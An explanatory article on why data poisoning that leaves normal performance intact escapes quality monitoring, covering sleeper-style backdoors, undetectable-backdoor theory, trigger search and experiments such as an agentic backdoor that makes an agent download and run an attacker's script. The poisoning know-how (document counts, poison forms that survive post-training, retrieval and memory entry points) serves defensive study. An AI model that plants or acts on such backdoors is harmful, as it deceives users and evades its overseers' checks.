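# Why data poisoning that leaves normal performance intact escapes quality monitoring

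## Poisoned data, hidden triggers and what quality tests measure

Data poisoning means tampering with the data that an AI system learns from or reads, to change how the system behaves. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces the first known attack to 2006, when researchers fed misleading traffic to a program that was learning to recognise computer worms. Large language models have made the problem more pressing because they take in more text than people could ever read, and strangers wrote most of it. Some poisoning simply makes a system worse, but some plants a backdoor, a rule that makes the system misbehave when a certain condition holds and behave normally otherwise.

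### An example with capital cities

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a simple example. Khilar fine-tuned SmolLM2, a small open language model, to answer questions about capital cities (fine-tuning is further training on a narrow set of examples). Users often include a guess in such questions. A user might ask for the capital of Peru and add that they think it is Quito. The model should still answer Lima, and after ordinary fine-tuning it usually does.

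Then Khilar poisoned the training set. One example in eight had a fixed phrase before the question, "Quartz ledger" in one version, and a target answer that agreed with whatever the user had suggested, right or wrong. The set also contained similar phrases followed by correct answers, so that the model would learn to react to this phrase rather than to any odd opening. The resulting model still tells most people that the capital of Peru is Lima, but it agrees with a user who suggests Quito if the phrase comes before the question.

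The phrase is the trigger, the condition that activates the backdoor, and the false agreement is the payload, the misbehaviour that results. The trigger here is a string of words, but a topic, a file path or a kind of situation can also be a trigger. The model's ordinary answers give no clue to the phrase. Blind guessing will not find it either, because the model's vocabulary holds 49,152 tokens (words and pieces of words) and the trigger is four tokens long, so there are nearly six billion billion possible phrases.

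Two numbers measure how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload. Khilar found a rate near 1.00 on 96 prompts. Clean accuracy is the score on inputs without the trigger. It was about 0.88 on another 96 prompts, the same as without the backdoor. With so few prompts, chance alone could move the score by about six points, so neither Khilar nor an owner running the same test could detect a real loss of one or two points.

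"Clean accuracy" does not always measure the same thing, which matters when comparing results. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They define clean accuracy as the share of outputs that stay in English when the trigger is absent. A model could score perfectly on this measure even if it had become worse at other tasks.

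The poison rate is the share of the data that someone has tampered with. In the capitals example, it is 12.5% of the training examples, which is very high. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues added to the training data of their largest model made up only 0.00016% of its tokens.

A fourth number, the false positive rate, is the share of clean models, documents or inputs that a defender's detector wrongly flags. Khilar's detector, which looks for traces of the trigger in the model's weights without running it, at first flagged two of six clean models. Both had been trained at an unusually low learning rate, and the detector misclassified that difference in training as a backdoor. After a correction it flagged none of the six, but six models are too few to estimate the rate precisely. A detector that wrongly flags a third of all clean models would still pass six in a row about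 one time in eleven.

### Where poison gets in

Poison can enter a language model system in four places. They differ in who can write to them and whether the poison ends up inside the model or in something the model reads.

The widest opening is pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for which developers scrape text from the public web. In principle anyone who can publish on the web can write to it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated what that means for one humble channel, the comment box. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers start from, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then swapped their own text for real comments in copies of such pages and ran the copies through a standard cleaning process. Text extraction kept 71.9% of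 the planted comments, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplied together,

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or about 0.13% of pages. That sounds like very little until one sets it beside Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training set. Text in automated adverts, on the other hand, hardly gets in at all, since it does not appear in the plain text that the crawlers' tools extract. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites. Their 3.4% counts pages that have comments, whether or not a moderator would have deleted a stranger's post, so the true figure is probably lower.

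Fine-tuning comes later and uses much smaller datasets, which outsiders usually cannot reach. According to *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), an outsider can poison pretraining by putting content on the web, but poisoning a later stage requires access to some part of the developer's own process. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who often supply fine-tuning data, but they add that the practicality of this is much less well studied. However, an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o used ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its training signals, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Those users contributed to the training data in a small way, without any special access.

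Poison from either stage ends up in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Microsoft's February 2026 account of its backdoor detection work distinguishes this from the more familiar danger of malicious code hidden in a model's files. Malware scanners are a first line of defence against hidden code, but a backdoor in the weights contains no code to scan for, because the model learned a conditional rule in the same way it learned everything else.

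The other two entry points do not change the model's weights. A retrieval corpus is the collection of documents that a system searches and reads before it answers, such as a company wiki behind an office chatbot. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which tests layered defences for such systems, assumes an attacker who can add a limited number of documents but cannot change the model or the search software. Anyone who can edit a shared wiki page or upload a file has this kind of access. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that the planted document can keep affecting answers across many queries and sessions while it stays in the corpus. The trigger is often just a subject. The payload appears when somebody asks a question that retrieves the planted document, and other questions get their usual answers.

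Agent memory consists of records that an AI agent saves from past work and reads again in later tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents build these records from web pages, documents, emails and software tool output, and later treat them as trusted knowledge. Current systems cannot robustly track where an entry came from. An attacker therefore needs no access to the memory itself. Getting the agent to read a malicious page during an ordinary task can be enough, and a single successful write can influence many later sessions. Dash and colleagues describe four routes into memory, only one of which is an explicit instruction to save something. In the other three, the model decides what to keep, for instance when it summarises a long session or turns a finished job into a reusable procedure. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in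 LLM Agents* (2026) also includes attackers who only send the agent ordinary queries.

NIST uses the word "poisoning" only for attacks at the training stage. It makes sense here to extend the term to documents and memory that a model merely reads, since the attacker's aim and the resulting pattern of behaviour can be the same. The difference still matters for testing, because a benchmark run on the model without its documents or memory cannot detect poison in either.

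### What developers watch

Standard quality monitoring consists of routine checks on whether a system works as well as it should. Most of these checks fall into four types.

During pretraining, developers follow the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text held back from training, averaged over every token of that text. Some report it as perplexity, the exponential of this average, which indicates how surprising the text is to the model. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports tracking it on one English and one Italian collection.

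Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and the score is an average over the questions. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a typical monitoring routine for training Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. Validation loss was tracked continuously, and five benchmarks were run after every 50 billion tokens of a 1.2-trillion-token run. Such benchmarks test general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, and their questions almost certainly won't contain an attacker's trigger phrase.

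Then people try the model out. OpenAI's internal experts spend time with each new version before launch, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Anthropic's engineers make spot checks and release changes to small "canary" groups first, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues* from September 2025. This kind of sampled review covers only what the reviewers happen to ask, which again means ordinary requests.

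The last check comes from users. OpenAI gives a new model to a small number of them and compares ratings, preferences and patterns of use in aggregate. Users also send complaints without being asked. The averages cover real traffic, so in principle they include everything people do with the system, but a rare fault barely affects them.

Accidental faults show how much quality monitoring can miss. On August 5, 2025, a software bug began sending about 0.8% of the requests for one of Anthropic's models to the wrong servers. The company's evaluations did not pick up the worse answers that users were reporting, and the first reports looked like normal variation. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, as complaints mounted and two further bugs appeared. Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, its programming tool. *An update on recent Claude Code quality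 reports* traced the trouble to three changes, each of which affected a different slice of traffic. The company's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first, and it finally identified them through users' feedback.

Neither case involved poisoning, and no one was trying to hide the faults. Users are a weaker safeguard against a backdoor because the victims may be few and may never learn that an answer was wrong. If the attacker types the trigger, no one else sees the payload.

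### Damage that does show

These checks can still catch some kinds of bad data. NIST separates "availability" poisoning, which makes a model worse on everything, from targeted and backdoor poisoning, which affect a small set of inputs. Availability attacks usually show up in standard performance figures. In an early example, attackers sent spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, and the spam filters that learned from it began to block good messages, a failure that users notice.

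Data can do this sort of damage without an attacker. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025), researchers continued the pretraining of four language models on junk posts from Twitter/X. Compared with models given a control set of the same size, these models got worse at reasoning and understanding long texts, which common benchmarks measure. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026) report in *Bielik 11B v3* that they ran benchmarks while training their Polish-language model because a falling score typically points to a problem in the dataset, and the damage is seldom reversible.

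Even when damage is broad, quality checks detect only what they measure. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users in general, without any trigger. OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but no launch test measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. It began withdrawing the update on April 28, four days after the rollout started.

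An attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reason to avoid visible damage. Khilar notes that a backdoor in the capitals model would be of little use if it wrecked clean accuracy, because the owner would notice. Souly and colleagues likewise describe an attacker who wants the trigger to produce the payload reliably, while the model's behaviour and abilities without the trigger stay unchanged. The attack is therefore designed to preserve normal scores, so a good score on ordinary inputs does not distinguish a clean model from one with a well-made backdoor.

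Any useful check has to measure something other than clean accuracy. Microsoft's researchers argue that detection is meaningful only if it assumes nothing about the trigger or what the backdoor does, since a real defender will know neither. The two questions are therefore which signals remain when clean accuracy does not change, and whether those signals still work on a held-out trigger, one that the people who built or ran the detector did not know at the time.

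## Theory: why average scores cannot show a rare, conditional fault

A benchmark score is an average over questions, so the damage that a backdoor does to it depends on how many of those questions contain the trigger. Call that share q. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × triggered accuracy,

where triggered accuracy is the share of correct answers on questions that contain the trigger. The backdoor lowers the score by q × (clean accuracy − triggered accuracy). If q is zero, the loss is zero too, however bad the payload. A longer test of the same kind doesn't help, because it only measures clean accuracy more precisely.

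### How common the trigger would have to be

Suppose a model answers 85% of 10,000 questions correctly. The luck of which questions are in the test gives that score a standard error of

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0036,

or 0.36 percentage points. A drop of two standard errors, about 0.71 points, is a common threshold for taking a change seriously. If the model fails every triggered question, the score falls by 0.85q, which reaches 0.71 points when q is about 0.84%. In other words, 84 of the 10,000 questions would have to contain the trigger. If the payload spoils only half of the triggered answers that would otherwise be right, the number doubles to 168. Some payloads never lower the score at all. A model that writes insecure code on a trigger loses nothing on a general-knowledge quiz, even if every question contains the trigger.

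A developer can detect smaller changes between the old and new versions of a model by giving both the same questions, because both are then tested on the same mix of easy and hard ones. This still doesn't help if none of the questions contains the trigger.

Validation loss follows the same formula, with loss in place of accuracy. Although the loss on a single token has no upper limit, a backdoor that added 10 to the loss on one token in a million would raise the average by only 0.00001. If the validation text comes from the same poisoned scrape as the training text, the backdoored model may even do slightly better on it than a clean model, because it has learned to predict the poison.

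In real traffic, by contrast, the probability q that a prompt contains the trigger may be tiny but not zero. The chance that at least one of n independent prompts contains the trigger is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 prompts include one | Prompts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 300,000 |
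| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 3,000,000 |

Even if a reviewer could recognise every fault, 10,000 clean results would show, with 95% confidence, only that the fault affects fewer than about 3 prompts in 10,000. On a service with 100 million prompts a day, that could still mean up to about 30,000 bad answers daily. Reviewers also miss faults, because a model with 85% accuracy gets about 1,500 of 10,000 questions wrong anyway, and one more wrong answer doesn't stand out. The estimate also assumes that the prompts are independent, and they may not be. An attacker who alone knows the trigger can wait until testing is over before using it.

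*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The program does well when the bank tests it on a sample of held-back applications. However, the firm has built it so that a tiny change to an application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, guarantees approval. Random spot checks miss this because applications with such a change are rare in the data the bank samples.

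Breaking a score down by subject can sometimes reveal the fault. If the trigger is a topic that accounts for 50 of the 10,000 questions, failing all 50 lowers the overall score by 0.43 points, which could easily be chance, but the score for that topic falls to zero. But the tester has to choose the right breakdown, and nobody would think to report a separate score for questions that begin with a particular meaningless phrase.

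### Why training allows the split

Bad training examples often don't make a model's ordinary answers any worse. An experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, helps to explain why. They fine-tuned FLAN-T5-small, a small language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. For one version, they inserted a neutral three-word phrase into 0.5% of the negative reviews and labelled those reviews positive.

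If the same wrong labels were applied without the phrase, about one negative review in 200 would be mislabelled, and nothing would distinguish it from the others. The best prediction for a negative review would then give "positive" a probability of half a percent, which would never change the model's answer. The phrase makes the wrong labels predictable, so the best prediction becomes "positive" whenever the phrase is present and the usual answer otherwise. Training favours this two-part rule because it predicts the labels better.

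Training on the clean examples preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. A weight change that made the model call ordinary negative reviews positive would increase the error on the great majority of the data, and further training would undo it. A change that takes effect only when the phrase is present doesn't increase the error on clean reviews, because they don't contain the phrase, so training on them doesn't undo it. The resulting model classified 90.9% of ordinary reviews correctly, and its attack success rate was 100%. Across all five poisoned models, which had different poison rates and two kinds of labelling, clean accuracy was between 90.5% and 91.7%, and attack success was at least 98%.

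### The size of a blind search

Guessing the trigger blindly is as hopeless here as it was for the capitals model. Li and colleagues estimate that there are about 30,000ᵏ possible triggers of k tokens, which is 27 trillion for three tokens. Trying every three-token trigger at a thousand guesses a second would take more than 850 years.

That estimate assumes that a nearly correct guess looks no different from a completely wrong one. Laboratory tests of trigger variations confirm that part of a trigger often has part of the effect. When it does, a searcher can build up the phrase one token at a time. Li and colleagues scored every token on how strongly it pushed the model towards a suspected target answer, with a penalty for words that naturally go with that answer (a word like "magnificent" makes a review positive without any backdoor). They kept the best 20, tried adding every other token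 to each of them in every order, kept the best 20 pairs and repeated the process for three tokens. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, this means testing fewer than five million candidates instead of 27 trillion. One word of the real trigger ranked among the top five single tokens in all five poisoned models. In the two models for which they list three-token results, the whole phrase ranked first in one and second in the other.

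The search was considerably easier because the model could give only two answers, and the searchers could test each as the possible payload. When a model writes free text and nobody knows the payload, it is much harder to tell whether a guess is getting closer.

Partial matches can also be less informative. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) trained models to misbehave only when a prompt contained all of a set of strings. The training data also included prompts with only some of the strings, paired with normal behaviour. Kaneko then used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, ran them through the backdoored model, and trained a second model to recognise the rule from the results. With one or two strings, this worked as well as if the defender had known the true rule when labelling the examples. With three to eight, it took roughly three times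 as many examples. With ten, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The search method had access to the payload, so these results also favour the defender.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Cryptography can remove the partial clues. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether a dishonest firm, like the one in the bank example, could plant a backdoor that no test would reveal. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An efficient algorithm here is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

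The answer depends on what the tester can inspect. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and read the outputs. With white-box access, the tester also has the complete description of the model, including its weights.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a firm can plant a backdoor in any classifier that is undetectable with black-box access. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which software publishers use to prove that an update is genuine. Someone with a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The firm adds a signature check to the classifier that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it answers as usual.

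A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The triggered inputs in the accuracy formula exist, but no efficient tester without the secret key can put one into the test. A tester who reads the weights might still notice the signature check, since this construction does not hide it.

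The white-box result is stronger but covers a narrower class of models, networks with one hidden layer whose first set of weights are random numbers that training never changes. The firm runs the agreed training algorithm on the client's own data, but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a secret pattern. Adding a secret key to any input then reverses the classifier's decision. To tell the patterned numbers from truly random ones, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A similar construction for another type of one-layer network relies instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a tightly connected group hidden in a random graph (the planted clique problem).

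Neither white-box construction covers transformers, the networks behind today's language models, or uses data poisoning. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because statistical methods can find the traces that such data leaves in a network.

Later work covers more kinds of model. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a 2024 extension to language models remains far from practical. It relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that any two with the same behaviour look alike. That paper's own construction is undetectable even to a tester with unlimited computing power. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) covers already trained models, with white-box access, but the attacker changes the weights directly.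 Such models have no natural population of clean versions to compare against, so the proof compares the backdoored models with copies of one clean model that have a little random noise added to their weights. No efficient test can tell the two groups apart.

### Whether the November 2026 lattice results matter

The white-box proof from 2022 assumes that a lattice problem is hard to solve. In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some lattice problems much faster than cryptographers had thought possible. A similar breakthrough on the problem used in the proof would undermine it.

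Some cryptographic systems use structured lattices, whose special algebraic properties make them more efficient, while others use generic lattices without those properties (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*). The new algorithm exploits the structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers who saw the work in advance, reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, quantum or otherwise, and that some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind unstructured systems. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, also writes that the generic problems apparently have not been broken.

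Goldwasser and colleagues assume only that no efficient algorithm works on *every* lattice, so their proof still holds if there is a fast method for one special family. Their black-box result works with any one-way function, and planted clique is a problem about graphs, so neither depends on lattices.

Researchers have also found attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer, and *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) extends this approach to unstructured problems. These attacks take slightly less than exponential time, which is still far longer than polynomial time, so they do not contradict the 2022 definition of undetectability. At most, an attacker might need a larger network for the same margin of safety.

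### When a defender can recognise a trigger

Detecting a backdoor is easier when the defender already has the suspicious input and only has to decide whether it is a trigger. A monitor that checks each prompt to a running system has this easier task. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this task as a game in which the defender has white-box access.

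The attacker first chooses a normal yes-or-no classifier and the distribution of inputs it will face. One input is then drawn at random from that distribution to serve as the trigger. The attacker builds a backdoored classifier that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the normal one on at most a fraction ε of inputs. Finally, the defender receives either the normal classifier with a random input or the backdoored classifier with the trigger, and must say which pair it is.

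If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on ε and on the VC dimension of the class of functions that the attacker can choose from. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination of yes and no. The defender's best probability of winning is

1 − (a constant) × VC dimension × ε,

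and never less than one half, which guessing achieves. The defender can be almost certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

The defender can win by learning the function again from the suspect classifier's own answers. The defender labels a random sample of inputs with the classifier and uses them to predict the answer on the input in question. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at least a four-in-five chance of missing every input that the attacker changed, so the prediction usually reflects normal behaviour. The defender repeats this many times, and if most predictions differ from the suspect classifier's answer, the input is probably the trigger. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, each sample contains about 200,000 inputs, and the proof gives the defender a winning probability of about 98.5%.

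A backdoor that changes the classifier's output on very few inputs therefore barely changes its average benchmark score. In this game, however, that rarity hurts the attacker, because the changed outputs depart from the classifier's general pattern, and comparing them with the relearned predictions exposes them.

For language models the guarantee is much weaker. If a model with a billion weights has a VC dimension of around a billion, which is only a rough guess, the theorem would be useful only if the backdoor affected far fewer than one input in a billion. The voting method also takes exponential time in general. It becomes efficient when the class of functions is efficiently learnable, but Christiano and colleagues also proved that some classes have no efficient defence. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, an attacker who can choose any reasonably small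 circuit can scramble it so that the defender cannot recognise the trigger even when given it.

Decision trees are one case where a defence is faster than learning. A decision tree answers by following a series of yes-or-no branches. An exception for a very rare input requires an unusually long path, so when all inputs are equally likely, the defender can reject any input that ends up too deep in the tree. The defender is checking how the classifier reached its answer, whereas a benchmark measures only whether the answer was right.

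None of this transfers directly to data poisoning. The positive results depend on the trigger being chosen at random, but a poisoner normally chooses it. Christiano and colleagues note that inserting an undetectable backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could pick the trigger. The negative result requires an attacker who can write the function directly, whereas a poisoner can only influence what training produces. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled circuit, although a trained model may well be hard to interpret in a looser sense.

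### Models poisoned through data alone

Kaneko considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels, or target answers, of the training examples. This covers the most common attacks on language models, in which poisoned examples pair the trigger with a bad answer. If training on poisoned examples produces a model that reliably separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones, then that training is a way to learn the attacker's rule. A defender with white-box access and equally many examples, correctly labelled as triggered or not, could run the same training and learn the same rule. Poisoning therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn, even if the rule uses a secret key.

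Kaneko tested the idea on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under an easy rule, the trigger was a large number at one secret position. Under a hard rule, it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers. Each score was the average of the accuracy on triggered inputs and the accuracy on ordinary inputs, so 0.5 is chance. With 10,000 triggered examples of the easy rule, the attacker's models scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on new inputs, and the defender's between 0.85 and 0.93. With only ten triggered examples, both sides' models stayed near 0.5. Under the hard rule, neither side's models did better than chance, even with 10,000. The attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples but had not learned a rule that worked on new ones.

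Backdoors with more natural triggers gave similar results. Kaneko tried three published attacks, whose triggers are sentence structure, writing style and patterns of word choice. The attacker's models scored 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90 respectively, and the defender's scored 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88. These triggers were designed to avoid particular detectors, but they were no harder to learn once the defender had labelled examples.

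The theorem does not cover an attacker who edits the weights, controls the randomness of training or optimises the training texts against a secret key. It also does not apply to poison in a retrieval corpus or agent memory, where no training takes place. The accuracy formula still applies to those two cases, with q as the share of test questions that make the system read the planted text.

For ordinary poisoning of a language model, then, the defender's main difficulty is getting triggered examples, not cryptography. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, collecting 10,000 triggered prompts from ordinary traffic would take about ten billion prompts, and the defender would still have to work out which ones contained it. Kaneko notes that in practice such examples come from people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, or from investigations after something has gone wrong.

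## Experiments on pretraining data scraped from the web

Souly and colleagues tested whether a few hundred poisoned documents can affect a model when they are mixed with hundreds of millions of good ones. They kept the number of poisoned documents constant while the models and their training data grew. Earlier experiments had fixed the poison as a percentage of the training data, which made large models look safer because an attacker would have to publish far more text to reach the same share.

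### A fixed number of documents

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The others, which were all one of the two smallest sizes, received half or twice that amount. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 documents in which gibberish followed a rare trigger string.

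To measure the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. A rise of 50 is enough to indicate visibly damaged text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but it learned the backdoor from the same number of examples.

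The language-switching backdoor gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, not on how much clean text came between them. One backdoored version scored within one percentage point of the original on all eight benchmarks, and slightly higher on four.

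For a defender, a fixed count of poisoned documents is much worse than a fixed percentage. If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of a 260-billion-token training set, they would need about 155,000 documents of the length used here, and twice as many if the training set doubled, whereas a fixed requirement of 250 documents would not grow. If the average document in that training set has 1,000 tokens, 250 poisoned documents are only about one in a million, and a reviewer would have to read some three million random documents for a 95% chance of seeing one. Even a filter that removes 99% of poisoned documents would leave the 250 the attacker needs if 25,000 reached it.

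Validation loss is unlikely to reveal so little poison either. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the data was corrupted. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ,

where ε is the poison rate and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If a were 1, reducing the poison rate from 0.1% to 0.00016% would make the rise about 600 times smaller. If a were 2, which their theory predicts when the training loss responds smoothly to the poison, it would be about 400,000 times smaller. They used untargeted poison at higher rates, so this is only a rough guide to backdoors. Measuring Δ also requires a clean twin of the model, which a developer with a poisoned training set doesn't have.

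### What clean training removes

Souly and colleagues also continued training some poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone. The backdoor faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. Immediately after poisoning, the models sometimes switched to German when given a string that merely resembled the trigger, but clean training corrected most of these mistakes faster than it weakened the backdoor. A tester guessing at triggers would therefore have had fewer near misses to learn from, even though the real trigger still often worked.

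Before releasing a model, developers usually put it through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando et al., 2024) tested whether poison survives this step. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns to favour the better of two answers.

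"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" tested four attacks, three of which survived the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. In the first, a trigger made the model answer up to 100% of prompts with gibberish. This attack still worked when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned, and without the trigger the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones. In the second, a trigger made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose confidential instructions. The third had no trigger string, but biased the model's answers whenever someone asked it to compare two particular products or facts.

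The attack that failed was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. After post-training, the trigger caused no measurable increase in unsafe answers, but it often made the model incoherent. Post-training had therefore removed the intended payload but not every effect of the trigger.

Refusal training may have worked here because it targets that payload directly. Similarly, when Souly and colleagues trained their poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, the language-switching backdoor almost disappeared. But they knew what the payload was, and a developer who didn't would include the right examples only by luck.

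Post-training can also reverse the drop in performance that might have revealed a backdoor. *Kerkoporta* (2026) planted a backdoor in coding agents through fine-tuning, and their scores on ordinary tasks fell. Twelve steps of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, raised the smaller agent's score above the clean baseline but left the attack success rate essentially unchanged.

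### A backdoor that runs commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues tested a payload much more dangerous than gibberish. Their backdoor makes an agent run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and executes it on the user's machine.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, and the rest came from FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. They then post-trained each model on clean data to make it an agent that answers requests with terminal commands, using supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, DPO on safety preferences, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks. They repeated the whole process three times for each poisoned model, with different random seeds.

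One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic". An Anthropic employee might type such a path in a normal request, so the attacker would not have to do anything after poisoning the data.

The poison also came in two forms. Some documents were sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the payload. Others were ordinary-looking technical documents that described the connection between trigger and payload as a fact. The technical documents worked far better. At 4 billion parameters, with the file-path trigger, they succeeded 92.7% of the time, against 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a learned pattern of conversation but never contradicts a learned belief. *Alignment Pretraining*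 (2026) offers some indirect support, since it found that the effects of pretraining text about AI persisted through post-training and further fine-tuning on harmless tasks.

The table shows the results for the ordinary-looking documents after all post-training. Each figure is the average of three runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

| Model size | File path: at least once in 32 attempts | File path: single attempt | Rare string: at least once in 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
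|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% |

None of the file paths in the test appeared in the poison, so the models had learned a general pattern. Before post-training, the 4-billion-parameter models produced the payload on an average of 30.2% of file-path prompts, with individual runs ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 92.0%, probably because it taught the models the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. Even a tester who knew the trigger could therefore have underestimated the backdoor by testing before fine-tuning.

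Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. On 300 terminal tasks after post-training, the poisoned models chose the right first word of the command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. With so few tasks, chance could easily explain that gap. The post-trained models never produced the payload on these tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts on versions of the rare-string prompts without the trigger. A benchmark average would not reveal such rare payloads, though a monitor that screens commands before they run might catch one.

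### How to read the success rates

The larger figures in the table count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the payload. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a 1.8% chance per attempt would give a 44% chance of at least one success in 32. The measured figure for the rare string was 10.5%, because the successes were concentrated in certain prompts and training runs.

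Measuring success over 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who can wait while many people use the agent, since one success may be enough. The single-attempt rate is closer to the risk one user takes with one request, and it is still about one in two for the largest model with the file-path trigger. From the smallest model to the largest, success with that trigger grows about sevenfold over 32 attempts but about seventyfold for a single attempt.

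The results at lower poison rates are much less certain. With the rare string and the largest model, 0.8% of prompts produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts when the poison rate was 0.01%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the figure was 1.4%. Using a twentieth of the poison probably didn't make the attack stronger. With 1,000 prompts, these figures represent 8 and 14 successes, and the difference could be due to chance.

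Each of these figures also comes from a single training run, because the researchers had limited computing power. Three runs with identical settings at 0.1% produced rates from 3.8% to 20.0%, so one run cannot establish a typical rate. It does show that a backdoor can survive at this level, since the same model never produced the payload on those tasks without the trigger.

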